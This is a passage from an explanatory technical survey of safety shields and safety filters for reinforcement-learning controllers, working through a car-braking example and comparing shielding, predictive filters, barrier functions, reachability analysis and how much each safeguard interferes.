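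All of this assumes that the controller can see the full state. If it can't, it has to reason about the set of states it might be in. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) points out that there can be exponentially more of these sets than states. For example, a game with 20 states has more than a million possible sets.

### Cutting a continuous system into cells

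In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) use the example of a player who must keep a ball bouncing and should use as few hits as possible. Ten times a second, the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when it is at least 4 metres up. The bouncing ball is a *hybrid system*, which mixes smooth motion with sudden changes such as a bounce. It has infinitely many states, since its height and velocity can take any value in a range, so they divide the range of heights and velocities into small rectangular cells and play the safety game on the cells.

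It is difficult to work out which cells the ball could reach from a given cell, because each cell contains infinitely many starting points. For many hybrid systems, no algorithm can solve this problem exactly in every case. Brorholt and colleagues simulate the motion from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends up. With 3.6 million cells, computing the shield took 19 minutes using 16 points per cell, and 41 hours using a method that encloses every possible outcome.

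The faster method does not provide a hard guarantee, because a few simulations can miss a cell that the ball could reach. The researchers tested the shield by running an agent that chose actions at random for a million episodes, and found no failure. When they used larger cells and only four points in each, they found a failure.

An experiment on a voltage converter shows how such misses can go unnoticed. On a coarse grid with two points per dimension, the algorithm produced a shield that passed the statistical test. With three or four points per dimension, it concluded that even the starting state was unsafe. The extra points revealed transitions that the first attempt had missed, so the first shield had no valid proof on that grid.

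Brorholt and colleagues also compared training with the shield in place (pre-shielding) to adding it only after training (post-shielding). Koenighofer and colleagues use these terms differently, for whether the shield acts before or after the learner chooses an action. In a cruise-control task, where one car follows another as closely as it safely can, the average cost was 6,912 with pre-shielding and 11,371 with post-shielding. A policy trained without the shield may depend on actions that the shield then blocks.

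Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turned the method into an automatic tool, *Uppaal Coshy*. It computed a shield for the bouncing ball with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds, then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 regions, small enough to be practical on an embedded computer. When the ball's height was replaced with its energy as a coordinate, the tool needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, because energy determines how high the ball will bounce and so whether the player will get another chance to hit it. The tool still relies on simulation, so its guarantees are statistical too.

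### Rules that change while the system runs

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each new obstacle changes the failure set. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) tests a robot that sees a small square around itself. On the coarsest grid, this square has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so preparing a shield for every possible layout would mean solving $2^{400}$ games.

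Corsi and colleagues solve 400 games, one for each cell that could be blocked, instead of a new game for every layout of obstacles. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow. This can leave a state with no actions, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program then removes that state, along with every action that might lead to it, and repeats this until every remaining state has at least one action. They prove that, on the finite model, the resulting shield allows exactly the same actions as one computed from scratch for that layout.

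The next shield must also accept the state the robot is about to enter. The program ensures this by treating everything out of sight as an obstacle. As the robot moves, some of these assumed obstacles turn out to be open floor, which only makes the next shield more permissive.

Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and recomputing them from scratch took up to five times as long. The robot's model uses steps of a tenth of a second, so many updates would come too late for a robot acting at that rate. In the simulations, the robot also sometimes got stuck.

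### Choosing the best safe action

When a shield rejects an action, there may be several safe substitutes, and some may be much better for the task than others. Corsi and colleagues pick the one closest to the original action but describe finding the best one as an open problem.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a program that chooses actions by expected value. The learner has a table of *Q-values*, each an estimate of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. If the learner's plan would become unsafe within a set number of steps, the program copies the nearby part of the table and updates the copy by simulating steps with the shield in force. It then picks the action with the highest updated value, apart from an occasional random choice. The ordinary shield still checks that action, so poor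 predictions can waste time but can't make the action unsafe. The program interferes earlier than an ordinary shield would, to try to avoid a dead end.

The researchers trained a learner on a small grid, then put new obstacles across its usual route. When a shield replaced every unsafe action with "stop", the learner stayed in front of the obstacles permanently. Choosing actions by Q-values without looking further ahead made it go round in a loop. Looking one step further ahead got it to the goal on a path about 6% longer than the shortest one. Looking two steps further ahead reduced the excess to about 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

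On another grid, a gate was closed until the third time step. The simple shield did best here because stopping in front of the gate happened to be the right move. Jin and colleagues note that this shield would have done badly if the gate had stayed closed for longer.

### Shielding software

Pranger and Könighofer built their Python library, TempestPy, around Gymnasium, the usual interface between learning algorithms and their environments. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A few lines of code then wrap the environment so that the learner receives a list of allowed actions at each step. Setting the risk threshold to zero and modelling the environment as an opponent produces a worst-case shield like the tank's.

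Outside TempestPy's own grid worlds, the user must write a function that translates the learner's observations into the model's states. That function deserves as much scrutiny as the model, because an error in it would make the shield look up the safe actions for the wrong state. The library also stores every state separately, which limits it to small problems, but Pranger and Könighofer plan to add more compact representations.

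## How are actions checked and corrected in continuous systems?

For a car, a shield's table of safe actions would need infinitely many rows, and dividing the car's distances and speeds into cells takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Most safety filters test only whether the action the policy has just proposed is safe in the current state, which doesn't require a table. Some predict what would happen after the action, and others evaluate a function prepared in advance.

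Take the car that is driving towards a wall with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². It is now 16 m away and moving at 10 m/s, its safeguard makes a decision only every half second, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The car would cover 5.25 m before the next decision and would then be moving at 11 m/s, so it needs

$$5.25 + \frac{11^2}{2 \cdot 5} = 17.35\ \text{m}.$$

It has only 16 m, so the safeguard refuses the action and has to find another.

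### Three ways to correct an action

Krasowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how they change the policy's proposed action. Here $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the executed action, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$.

*Replacement* swaps a refused action for a safe one that need not resemble it:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } a_{\text{prop}} \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

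Here $\psi$ is any rule that returns a safe action. It is usually the fallback policy, so the car brakes at 5 m/s². A random safe action would also work, but picking one requires knowing more of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues note that in fast, complicated situations there may only be time for the fallback.

*Projection* moves a refused action to the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert.$$

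For the car, this is the largest acceleration $a$ that still leaves room to stop:

$$5 + \frac{a}{8} + \frac{(10 + a/2)^2}{10} \le 16, \quad\text{which gives}\quad a \le 0.87\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

So the car still speeds up, but less than it would have under the policy's original action. "Nearest" has an obvious meaning when only one number is being corrected. If the policy also steers, someone has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking.

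*Masking* changes what the policy can choose in the first place. If the policy $\pi$ picks from a short list of actions, the safeguard sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Suppose the policy would accelerate at 2 m/s² with probability 0.6, coast with probability 0.3 and brake fully with probability 0.1. Masking the acceleration raises the probability of coasting to 0.75 and of full braking to 0.25.

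For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the whole range of actions into the safe part:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\text{safe}}_{\max} - a^{\text{safe}}_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + a^{\text{safe}}_{\min}.$$

If the car's full range runs from −5 to 2 m/s², the safe part runs from −5 to 0.87. A request for 2 becomes 0.87, but a request to coast, which was already safe, becomes braking at 0.81 m/s². Their version also requires the two ranges to have the same centre. This would narrow the car's safe range to between −3.87 and 0.87 and rule out full braking, which is the action the car most needs.

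Replacement and projection leave the car in different situations half a second later. After replacement, the car is 11.6 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s. If the policy outputs 2 m/s² again, the car needs only 11.2 m to accelerate for another half second and then stop, so the safeguard allows the action and the car lurches forward. After projection, the car is 10.9 m from the wall at 10.4 m/s, with no margin left, and has to brake fully until it stops at the wall. Projection makes the smallest change now, even if this forces a much larger one later. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, replacement gave the best average performance, although it is the simplest of the three methods.

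All three corrections require a way to determine which actions are safe. A formula is available for the car, but usually not for a walking robot or a drone flying among trees. Control engineers have four main ways to check whether an action is safe.

### Simulating the fallback

*Model predictive shielding*, which Bastani introduced, simulates one step of the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state according to the model and $\pi_b$ is the fallback, then

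$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } f(s, a_{\text{prop}}) \text{ is recoverable} \\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As before, a state is recoverable if the fallback can bring the system safely to rest from there within $N$ steps. In the simulation, the car accelerates for half a second, then brakes fully and hits the wall at 3.7 m/s, so the safeguard brakes now.

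Designers prepare the fallback and the resting region beforehand. While the system runs, the safeguard simulates at most $N$ steps of the fallback for each decision, so the computation grows in proportion to $N$. The method doesn't require a description of the whole safe set, which makes it attractive for systems with many variables. Hobbs and colleagues add that it is easy to adapt, because a new obstacle or a heavier load only requires updating the simulation.

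The resting region is hardest to construct for a machine that can't stand still. Without control, a pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest disturbance. Bastani therefore approximates the motion near the balance point by linear equations and computes the best controller for those equations. This controller comes with a function $V(s) = s^\top P s$, which is zero at the balance point and grows with distance from it. A computer then searches for the largest $\epsilon$ for which it can prove that, throughout the region $V(s) \le \epsilon$, the controller never increases $V$ and the pole stays within its angle limit. A pole that starts in this region therefore stays in it.

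The proof method works only for equations built from polynomials, and the equations for the cart and pole aren't. Bastani used a degree-5 polynomial approximation and acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold for such approximations, although they are accurate enough for the system to be safe in practice.

Bastani's early experiment tested a safeguard on one simulated machine, a cart and pole with known physics. The cart had to move right at a speed of 0.1 while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. With the safeguard, which looked up to 100 steps ahead, the pole always stayed within this limit. Each result came from 100 random runs.

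The method depends on accurate predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer fallback manoeuvre makes the prediction more sensitive to noise. The computer checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so the real path could touch the failure set between checks. Shorter time steps or a buffer around the failure set address this problem.

The fallback may also fail where the policy would have succeeded. Suppose the policy is steering around an obstacle and the fallback brakes in a straight line. If the car can no longer stop in time, the safeguard stops the policy from continuing the turn, even though completing it would be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to judging safety by the fallback's path instead of the policy's. A later method called gatekeeper partly corrects the problem by also considering later times to switch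 to the fallback.

### Searching for a plan

A *predictive safety filter* isn't tied to one fallback manoeuvre. It searches for any sequence of $N$ actions that keeps the system safe and ends in a *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can keep it safe from then on. Among all such plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended their earlier filter for linear systems in this way. In its basic form, the search is

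$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}} \quad & \lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_0 \rVert \\
\text{subject to} \quad & s_0 = \text{the current state}, \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \\
& \text{every } s_i \text{ and } a_i \text{ within its limits}, \\
& s_N \text{ in the terminal set.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The system executes $a_0$, and the filter searches again at the next step. For the car, the terminal set can be the states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. With a plan of six half-second steps, the filter finds the same answer as projection, which is to accelerate at 0.87 m/s² and then brake.

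From 10 m/s, the car takes two seconds to stop, so no plan of three half-second steps can end at a standstill, and the search fails. With four steps, the only plan that works is to brake fully from the start, even if the wall is a kilometre away. A longer plan gives the policy more freedom but makes the search harder. Designers can also enlarge the terminal set, for example by including slow driving far from the wall.

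A search can fail even though the previous one succeeded. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this as follows:

1. The filter looks for a full plan of $N$ steps. If there is one, it executes the first action.
2. If there isn't, it looks for a plan of $N-1$ steps. One must exist, because the unused part of the last plan still leads to the terminal set.
3. If full plans remain unavailable, it shortens the search by one step each time.
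4. When no steps are left, the system has reached the terminal set, and the controller for that set takes over.

The second step is another form of the induction proof. The filter already has a safe way to continue, whatever the policy proposes. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) uses a terminal set with a controller that keeps the system inside it. The filter can then always extend the old plan by one step inside the set, so a full plan always exists.

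Both arguments assume that the real system follows the model exactly. If it doesn't, the old plan may not lead where it should. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for model error by tightening the limits a little more at each step of the plan and keeping the plan away from states where the model is unreliable. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) with a weak motor, without going beyond 185 degrees. The initial model was based on a little data from around the hanging position. Each plan had 20 steps and ended with the pendulum near the bottom and moving slowly, where it is safe with the motor off. A simple learning algorithm practised in episodes of 70 steps, and the model improved after each one. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached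 the top without breaking a limit. The filter interfered less as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner broke the limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's result comes from one task with two state variables. They also chose the amount of tightening by running random simulations, so the result depends partly on testing. A standard optimization program completed the search in real time, but this gets harder with more variables and longer plans. Bastani gave this difficulty as a reason to simulate a fixed fallback instead, and noted that the earlier predictive filters had focused on linear systems, where the search is easier.

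Moving obstacles cause another difficulty because standing still is a safe terminal state in front of a wall but not in the path of a lorry. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the terminal set may then change over time, and they know of no straightforward way to account for this and keep the safety proof.

The search can enforce more than safety. A filter that only prevents collisions might let a car wander within its lane indefinitely. Milios and colleagues add a limit on how far the plan can stray from a reference path, and lower the limit as the car drives. In their driver-assistance simulation, the filter therefore also brings the car back to the path.

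### Control barrier functions

The third method replaces the prediction with a single inequality. A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, the margin $d - v^2/(2b)$ can serve as $h$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the maximum braking deceleration. The margin is currently 6 m.

To keep $h$ from going negative, it would be enough to forbid any decrease once $h$ reaches zero. But a filter that waits until then has to act abruptly and leaves no room for error. A barrier condition instead limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit gets stricter towards the edge. If the system moves according to $\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)a$, where $\dot{s}$ is the rate of change of the state, the condition is

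$$\nabla h(s) \cdot \big(f(s) + g(s)a\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The filter then solves

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and the limits on } a.$$

This is a *quadratic program*, because the quantity to minimize is a square and the condition is linear in the action. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably, so the hard part is finding $h$ beforehand.

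For the car, the margin changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/b)$. With $\alpha(h) = kh$, where $k$ is a constant that the designer picks, the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $k = 1$ per second, the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder, even though coasting would be safe. With $k = 2$, it may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². A larger $k$ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

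The second value hides a trap. The inequality has to hold at every instant, but this car keeps the same acceleration for half a second. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for that long, it ends up 15 cm short of the room it needs to stop. A condition on the next state avoids the problem:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

The number $\eta$ is the share of the margin that the car may use up in one step.

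| $\eta$ | Margin after half a second | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0 m | accelerate at 0.87 m/s² |
| 0.5 | at least 3 m | brake at 1.85 m/s² |
| 0 | at least 6 m | brake at 5 m/s² |

With $\eta = 1$, the barrier filter is the same as projection onto the car's safe actions. Smaller values make the car slow down earlier. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle whose controller always demands full acceleration towards an obstacle. The filters that switch to a fallback went from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier filters eased off gradually and stayed slightly further from the edge of the safe set.

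Choosing $h$ badly can make the filter useless. Even the distance to the wall, a natural choice, fails because it changes at the rate $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration. The condition then doesn't restrict the car's acceleration, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this is so even for a vehicle with unlimited brakes. The function also has to describe a controlled invariant set, or the program will at some point have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large set of this kind the key challenge of the method. Kim and colleagues say the main difficulty arises in systems with nonlinear motion and limited actuators, which include most real machines. One method, Backup CBF, gets around this difficulty by deriving the barrier conditions from a simulated fallback.

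Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, were early to combine barrier functions with reinforcement learning. Their method, *RL-CBF*, uses the step-by-step condition with two additions. It learns the errors in its model from data and allows for the remaining uncertainty, so its guarantee is one of high probability. It also includes a slack term $\epsilon$:

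$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) - \epsilon.$$

Making $\epsilon$ larger than zero carries a very large penalty, so the program does this only if no available action meets the original condition. The system then gets the action that violates the condition least instead of an error message. But the guarantee is weaker, because it only keeps the system within the larger set $h \ge -\epsilon/\eta$, which extends beyond the safe set.

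In the first of their two simulations, Cheng and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms to train controllers for a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overestimated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. The pendulum still never left the permitted range during training with the filter, while both algorithms far exceeded the limit without it. Under the first, untrained policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range. By the end of training, the policy kept the pendulum upright without any correction from the filter.

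The second simulation had five cars driving in a line. The learner controlled the fourth car and tried to save fuel. It had a crude model of its own car and inaccurate models of the neighbouring drivers, and every car's acceleration included random noise. The filter enforced a gap of 2 m. No run with the filter violated this limit, while almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but the filtered version still kept the required gap.

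These results are encouraging for such poor models, but they don't follow from the proof alone. Cheng and colleagues assumed that their safe sets were valid and did not compute them. They say that computing a valid set is difficult, and that without one the system may reach states where it can't remain safe.

### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest possible safe set. It treats control as a game against the worst-case disturbance, such as a gust of wind, much as a shield's safety game does for a finite model. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the failure set, negative inside it. The *value function* $V(s,T)$ is the smallest distance the system reaches within time $T$ when the controller tries to maximize that distance and the disturbance $w$ tries to minimize it. If $V$ is zero or less, the disturbance can force a failure within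 that time.

The value function starts as $V(s,0) = \ell(s)$ and changes with the length of the look-ahead according to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = \min\Big(0,\ \max_a \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,w)\Big),$$

where $f(s,a,w)$ is now the rate at which the state changes. The outer minimum ensures that $V$ never rises again, since a failure on the way counts even if the system would be far from danger later.

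A car at 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall shows why the look-ahead has to be long enough. Under full braking, it travels 7.5 m in one second, so a one-second look-ahead gives $V = 0.5$ and the state looks safe. Over two seconds it would need 10 m, so $V = -2$ and the crash is unavoidable. Looking further ahead doesn't change $V$. For any speed towards the wall, $V$ settles at the familiar margin, $d - v^2/(2b)$, as the look-ahead grows. This margin satisfies the equation because full braking leaves it unchanged and no other action does better.

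Once $V$ has converged, the states where it is positive form the interior of the largest safe set. A filter can leave the policy's actions unchanged until the next state would fall outside this set, and then apply the action that keeps $V$ highest. The set can also improve the other methods. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as both the largest valid terminal set for a predictive controller and the largest set a filter can enforce.

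The drawback is that computing $V$ takes a lot of memory and time. Few systems have a formula for $V$, so a computer has to store its value at every point of a grid. A hundred points per variable means ten thousand values for the car and a trillion for a vehicle with six variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* puts the practical limit at about five or six variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes.

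*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), which proposes a rival method without a grid, reports that computing the value function for a vehicle with six variables took over 115 hours and filled 2.4 GB, even on a reduced grid. That size allows at most about 30 points per variable. The controller that relied on this grid crashed before finishing three laps because it had to estimate values between such widely spaced points. Even when the theory is correct, it gives no protection if the safe set is stored too coarsely. Neural networks can replace the grid, and Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained them on problems with up to 80 variables in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. However, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that safe sets learned this way are approximate and have no formal guarantees.

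For small systems, the computation has become much faster. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a program for graphics processors that recomputes the whole set while the machine is running. On a single workstation card, it solved a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-variable one 61 times a second. On a small computer built for robots, it solved the three-variable problem 66 times a second, with 41 grid points per variable. In a slower, more precise mode, its result for the three-variable problem differed from the published result by 0.04% in the number of grid cells.

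Until now, engineers have usually computed the safe set once and stored it, so it became wrong as soon as the wind or the obstacles changed. Recomputing it at every step fixes this, but if the wind turns out to be stronger than the old set allowed for, the machine may already be outside the new one, where no filter can guarantee its safety. Designers therefore still have to assume a worst case from the start, as Corsi and colleagues did when they had their robot treat everything out of sight as an obstacle.

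Weekly and Bayen's closed-loop demonstration used the computed sets to decide which of six simulated quadcopters should respond to a wildfire in changing wind, not to filter the actions of a learned policy. The speed of the computation also does not remove the limit on the number of variables. Their four-variable grid had 31 points per variable, or nearly a million cells, and the same spacing with six variables would need almost a thousand times as many.

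## How little can a safeguard interfere?

Engineers often describe a safeguard as "minimally invasive". Some mean that it intervenes rarely, some that it changes each action as little as possible, and some that the machine still moves smoothly when the safeguard intervenes. These aims conflict even in a case as simple as a car driving towards a wall.

### The cost of the smallest correction

The car is again 16 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The safeguard chooses an action every half second, and the policy always proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Projection uses up the car's whole margin at once, so the car must then brake fully. Replacing the proposal with full braking leaves enough margin for the next proposal. A barrier condition, the third option, lets the car use up half of its margin per step.

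The table compares the first three decisions, for a car that was accelerating at 2 m/s² beforehand.

| Correction | Executed actions (m/s²) | Actions changed | Sum of the changes (m/s²) | Largest jump between actions (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.87, −5, −5 | 3 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Replacement by full braking | −5, 2, −5 | 2 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Barrier condition | −1.85, −3.19, −3.85 | 3 | 14.9 | 3.9 |

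Projection makes by far the smallest change at the first decision but the largest total change. Replacement changes the fewest actions, but the car lurches between full braking and acceleration. The barrier condition changes every action but gives the smoothest ride.

The ranking also depends on what the policy proposes next. If it proposes accelerating only once and then brakes fully on its own, projection changes a single action by 1.1 m/s², while replacement changes it by 7 m/s² for no benefit. Finding the smallest correction over a whole run therefore requires predicting what the policy will propose.

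Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, calls the standard barrier filter optimal only in a "myopic" sense, because it minimizes the correction at each instant and not over the whole run. He instead proposes doubling every correction. For example, a point at −1 on a line must not pass 0, and its controller requests a speed of 3 towards 0. A standard filter might allow a speed of 1, which is a correction of −2. Doubling the correction to −4 gives a speed of −1, so the point moves away from 0.

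Krstic proves that the doubled correction is optimal over unlimited time for an objective that rewards both distance from the boundary and closeness to the request. But he starts with the filter and works out which objective it optimizes, so the proof doesn't show that doubling reduces total interference. He describes the resulting filters as more conservative than the standard one.

### Interventions that safety does not require

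A correction can be the smallest possible and still be unnecessary. Suppose the designer gives the car a safe set that includes only speeds up to 10 m/s. Braking keeps the car inside this set, so the guarantee holds. But the safeguard will block every attempt to go faster than 10 m/s, even when the wall is a kilometre away. Coasting is then the smallest correction that keeps the car in the set, although the car could have sped up safely.

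A weak fallback policy has a similar effect. If the fallback brakes at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, compared with 10 m under full braking. A safeguard that relies on it has to step in much earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues could prove that their finite shields block only the actions they must, because their algorithm computes the largest safe set of the model.

A filter that uses the largest safe set can wait until the last moment before it switches to a safe control. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) calls such a filter "least restrictive". The name refers to the policy's freedom before the switch, but the switch itself can be as abrupt as full braking.

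A safeguard may also intervene because it has failed to find a safe plan that exists. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tries $N$ random plans from the state that the proposed action would lead to, and intervenes if none is safe. The paper proves a limit on needless interventions when

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

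If this many tries all fail, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, a random plan has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being safe. For $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.1\%$, this takes 1,582 plans. The filter may still miss a safe plan that it rarely samples, such as a precise swerve through a gap, so the limit's usefulness depends on how the filter picks its plans.

Kim and colleagues compare safeguards by their *filter-inactive set*, which contains the states where the safeguard leaves the policy's action unchanged:

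$$I = \{s : a_{\text{exec}}(s) = a_{\text{prop}}(s)\}.$$

At 10 m/s, the filter-inactive set for the accelerating car contains every distance of 17.35 m or more. If the policy coasted instead, the set would begin at 15 m. Training can therefore enlarge or shrink this set while the safe set stays the same. A larger filter-inactive set means that the safeguard intervenes in fewer states, but it does not measure how large or abrupt those interventions are.

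### When to switch to the fallback

Kim and colleagues examine three methods that use a simulated fallback to judge whether an action is safe.

*Model predictive shielding* tests a single switching time: it checks whether the fallback would still work from the next decision onwards.

*Gatekeeper* applies the same test to many switching times, up to a limit $T_H$, and keeps the longest one that passes:

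$$T^* = \max\{T \le T_H : \text{following the policy for } T \text{ and then the fallback is safe}\}.$$

The policy may act whenever $T^*$ is greater than zero.

*Backup CBF* uses the fallback only for prediction. It computes the path the system would take from the current state under the fallback and applies a barrier condition to points along that path. The system then executes the action closest to the policy's that meets all the conditions, so it may never carry out the fallback manoeuvre.

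Model predictive shielding accepts a state if it is safe to switch to the fallback at the next decision. Gatekeeper accepts all of these states, because the next decision is one of the switching times it tests. It also accepts states where the fallback would fail at the next decision but work later. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state in the interior of Backup CBF's filter-inactive set, though it may reject some on the edge.

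They then ran two driving tasks in simulation. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel down a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s. The fallback steered the robot into a pocket in the side wall. With Backup CBF and model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket during the obstacle's first pass, then left once the simulation found a later time at which the fallback would work.

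In the highway task, the policy kept a car at 10 m/s in its lane, which was clear. The fallback was to cross a lane where another vehicle was moving and enter an empty lane beyond it. Backup CBF and model predictive shielding triggered this lane change even though the car could safely have continued straight, while Gatekeeper let it continue.

| | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
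|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: policy left alone | 28.8% of the time | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: robot reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: computing time per decision | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms |
| Highway: policy left alone | 60.8% of the time | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: computing time per decision | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms |

The figures are averages over only five trials per task, with random starting conditions. Both tasks suit gatekeeper, because the policy is safe for a while in situations where the fallback is not. One of the researchers, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper. The percentages count a tiny correction the same as a complete takeover, which puts Backup CBF at a disadvantage, though this doesn't explain why its robot never reached the goal. On any task, gatekeeper provably accepts at least as many states as model predictive shielding, but its advantage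 could be much larger or smaller on other tasks.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its time limit is too short or the times it tests are too far apart. A longer or finer search takes more computation, although testing all the times in parallel cut the computation time in the hallway test to 1.30 ms. A poor fallback or an inaccurate model makes all three methods intervene more than they should.

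Waiting longer to switch to the fallback has another drawback for a learned policy. Suppose gatekeeper accepts a state because the fallback will work in five seconds but not sooner. For those five seconds, safety depends on the system following the simulated path. A learner that updates its policy or tries a random action could leave that path, so the safeguard would have to store the simulated actions and execute them. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) describes a version that stores a complete safe path and follows it until a new one passes the test. It also lets designers choose the switching time with any cost function, so they don't always have to run the policy for as long as possible.

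*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) reduces the same problem to three states: a start state, a second state and a failure state. The safety controller can keep the system in the start state, but from the second state it leads to failure. The untrusted controller moves the system back and forth between the start state and the second state, which is safe. A safeguard that relies on the safety controller must still block the untrusted one forever.

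They use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the untrusted controller acts, and the penalty for failure is so large that the best switching rule must be safe, provided a safe rule exists. In 100 simulated cruise-control runs, the learned rule used the untrusted controller 65.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a rule based on predicted reachable states. When a vehicle following a leader also had to avoid an obstacle, the learned rule did worse, at 52.5% compared with 77.9%.

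Neither rule caused a failure in those tests. But the theorem applies only to the best possible rule, and the second result suggests that training doesn't always find it. The learned rule is also specific to one untrusted controller, so it would need retraining whenever that controller changed.

### Chattering at the boundary

If a policy keeps heading for the edge of the safe set, the safeguard can end up pushing the system back, allowing the policy's next safe action, and pushing back again when the system returns to the edge. Control engineers call this *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that it can threaten safety as well as comfort. Engineers usually measure a model's errors during ordinary manoeuvres, but the errors may be larger when commands change very quickly.

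Chattering can also stop a machine from doing its job. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) simulated a loader with the standard predictive filter, which corrected only the next command. The loader chattered in front of the first obstacle and never got around it. On average, this filter changed the steering by 0.027 radians, less than two smoother filters (0.072 and 0.082), but it changed the speed by 1.304 m/s, far more than they did (0.010 and 0.022 m/s).

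Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce chattering by minimizing a weighted sum of the next $M$ corrections:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j \,\lVert \pi(s_j) - a_j \rVert^2.$$

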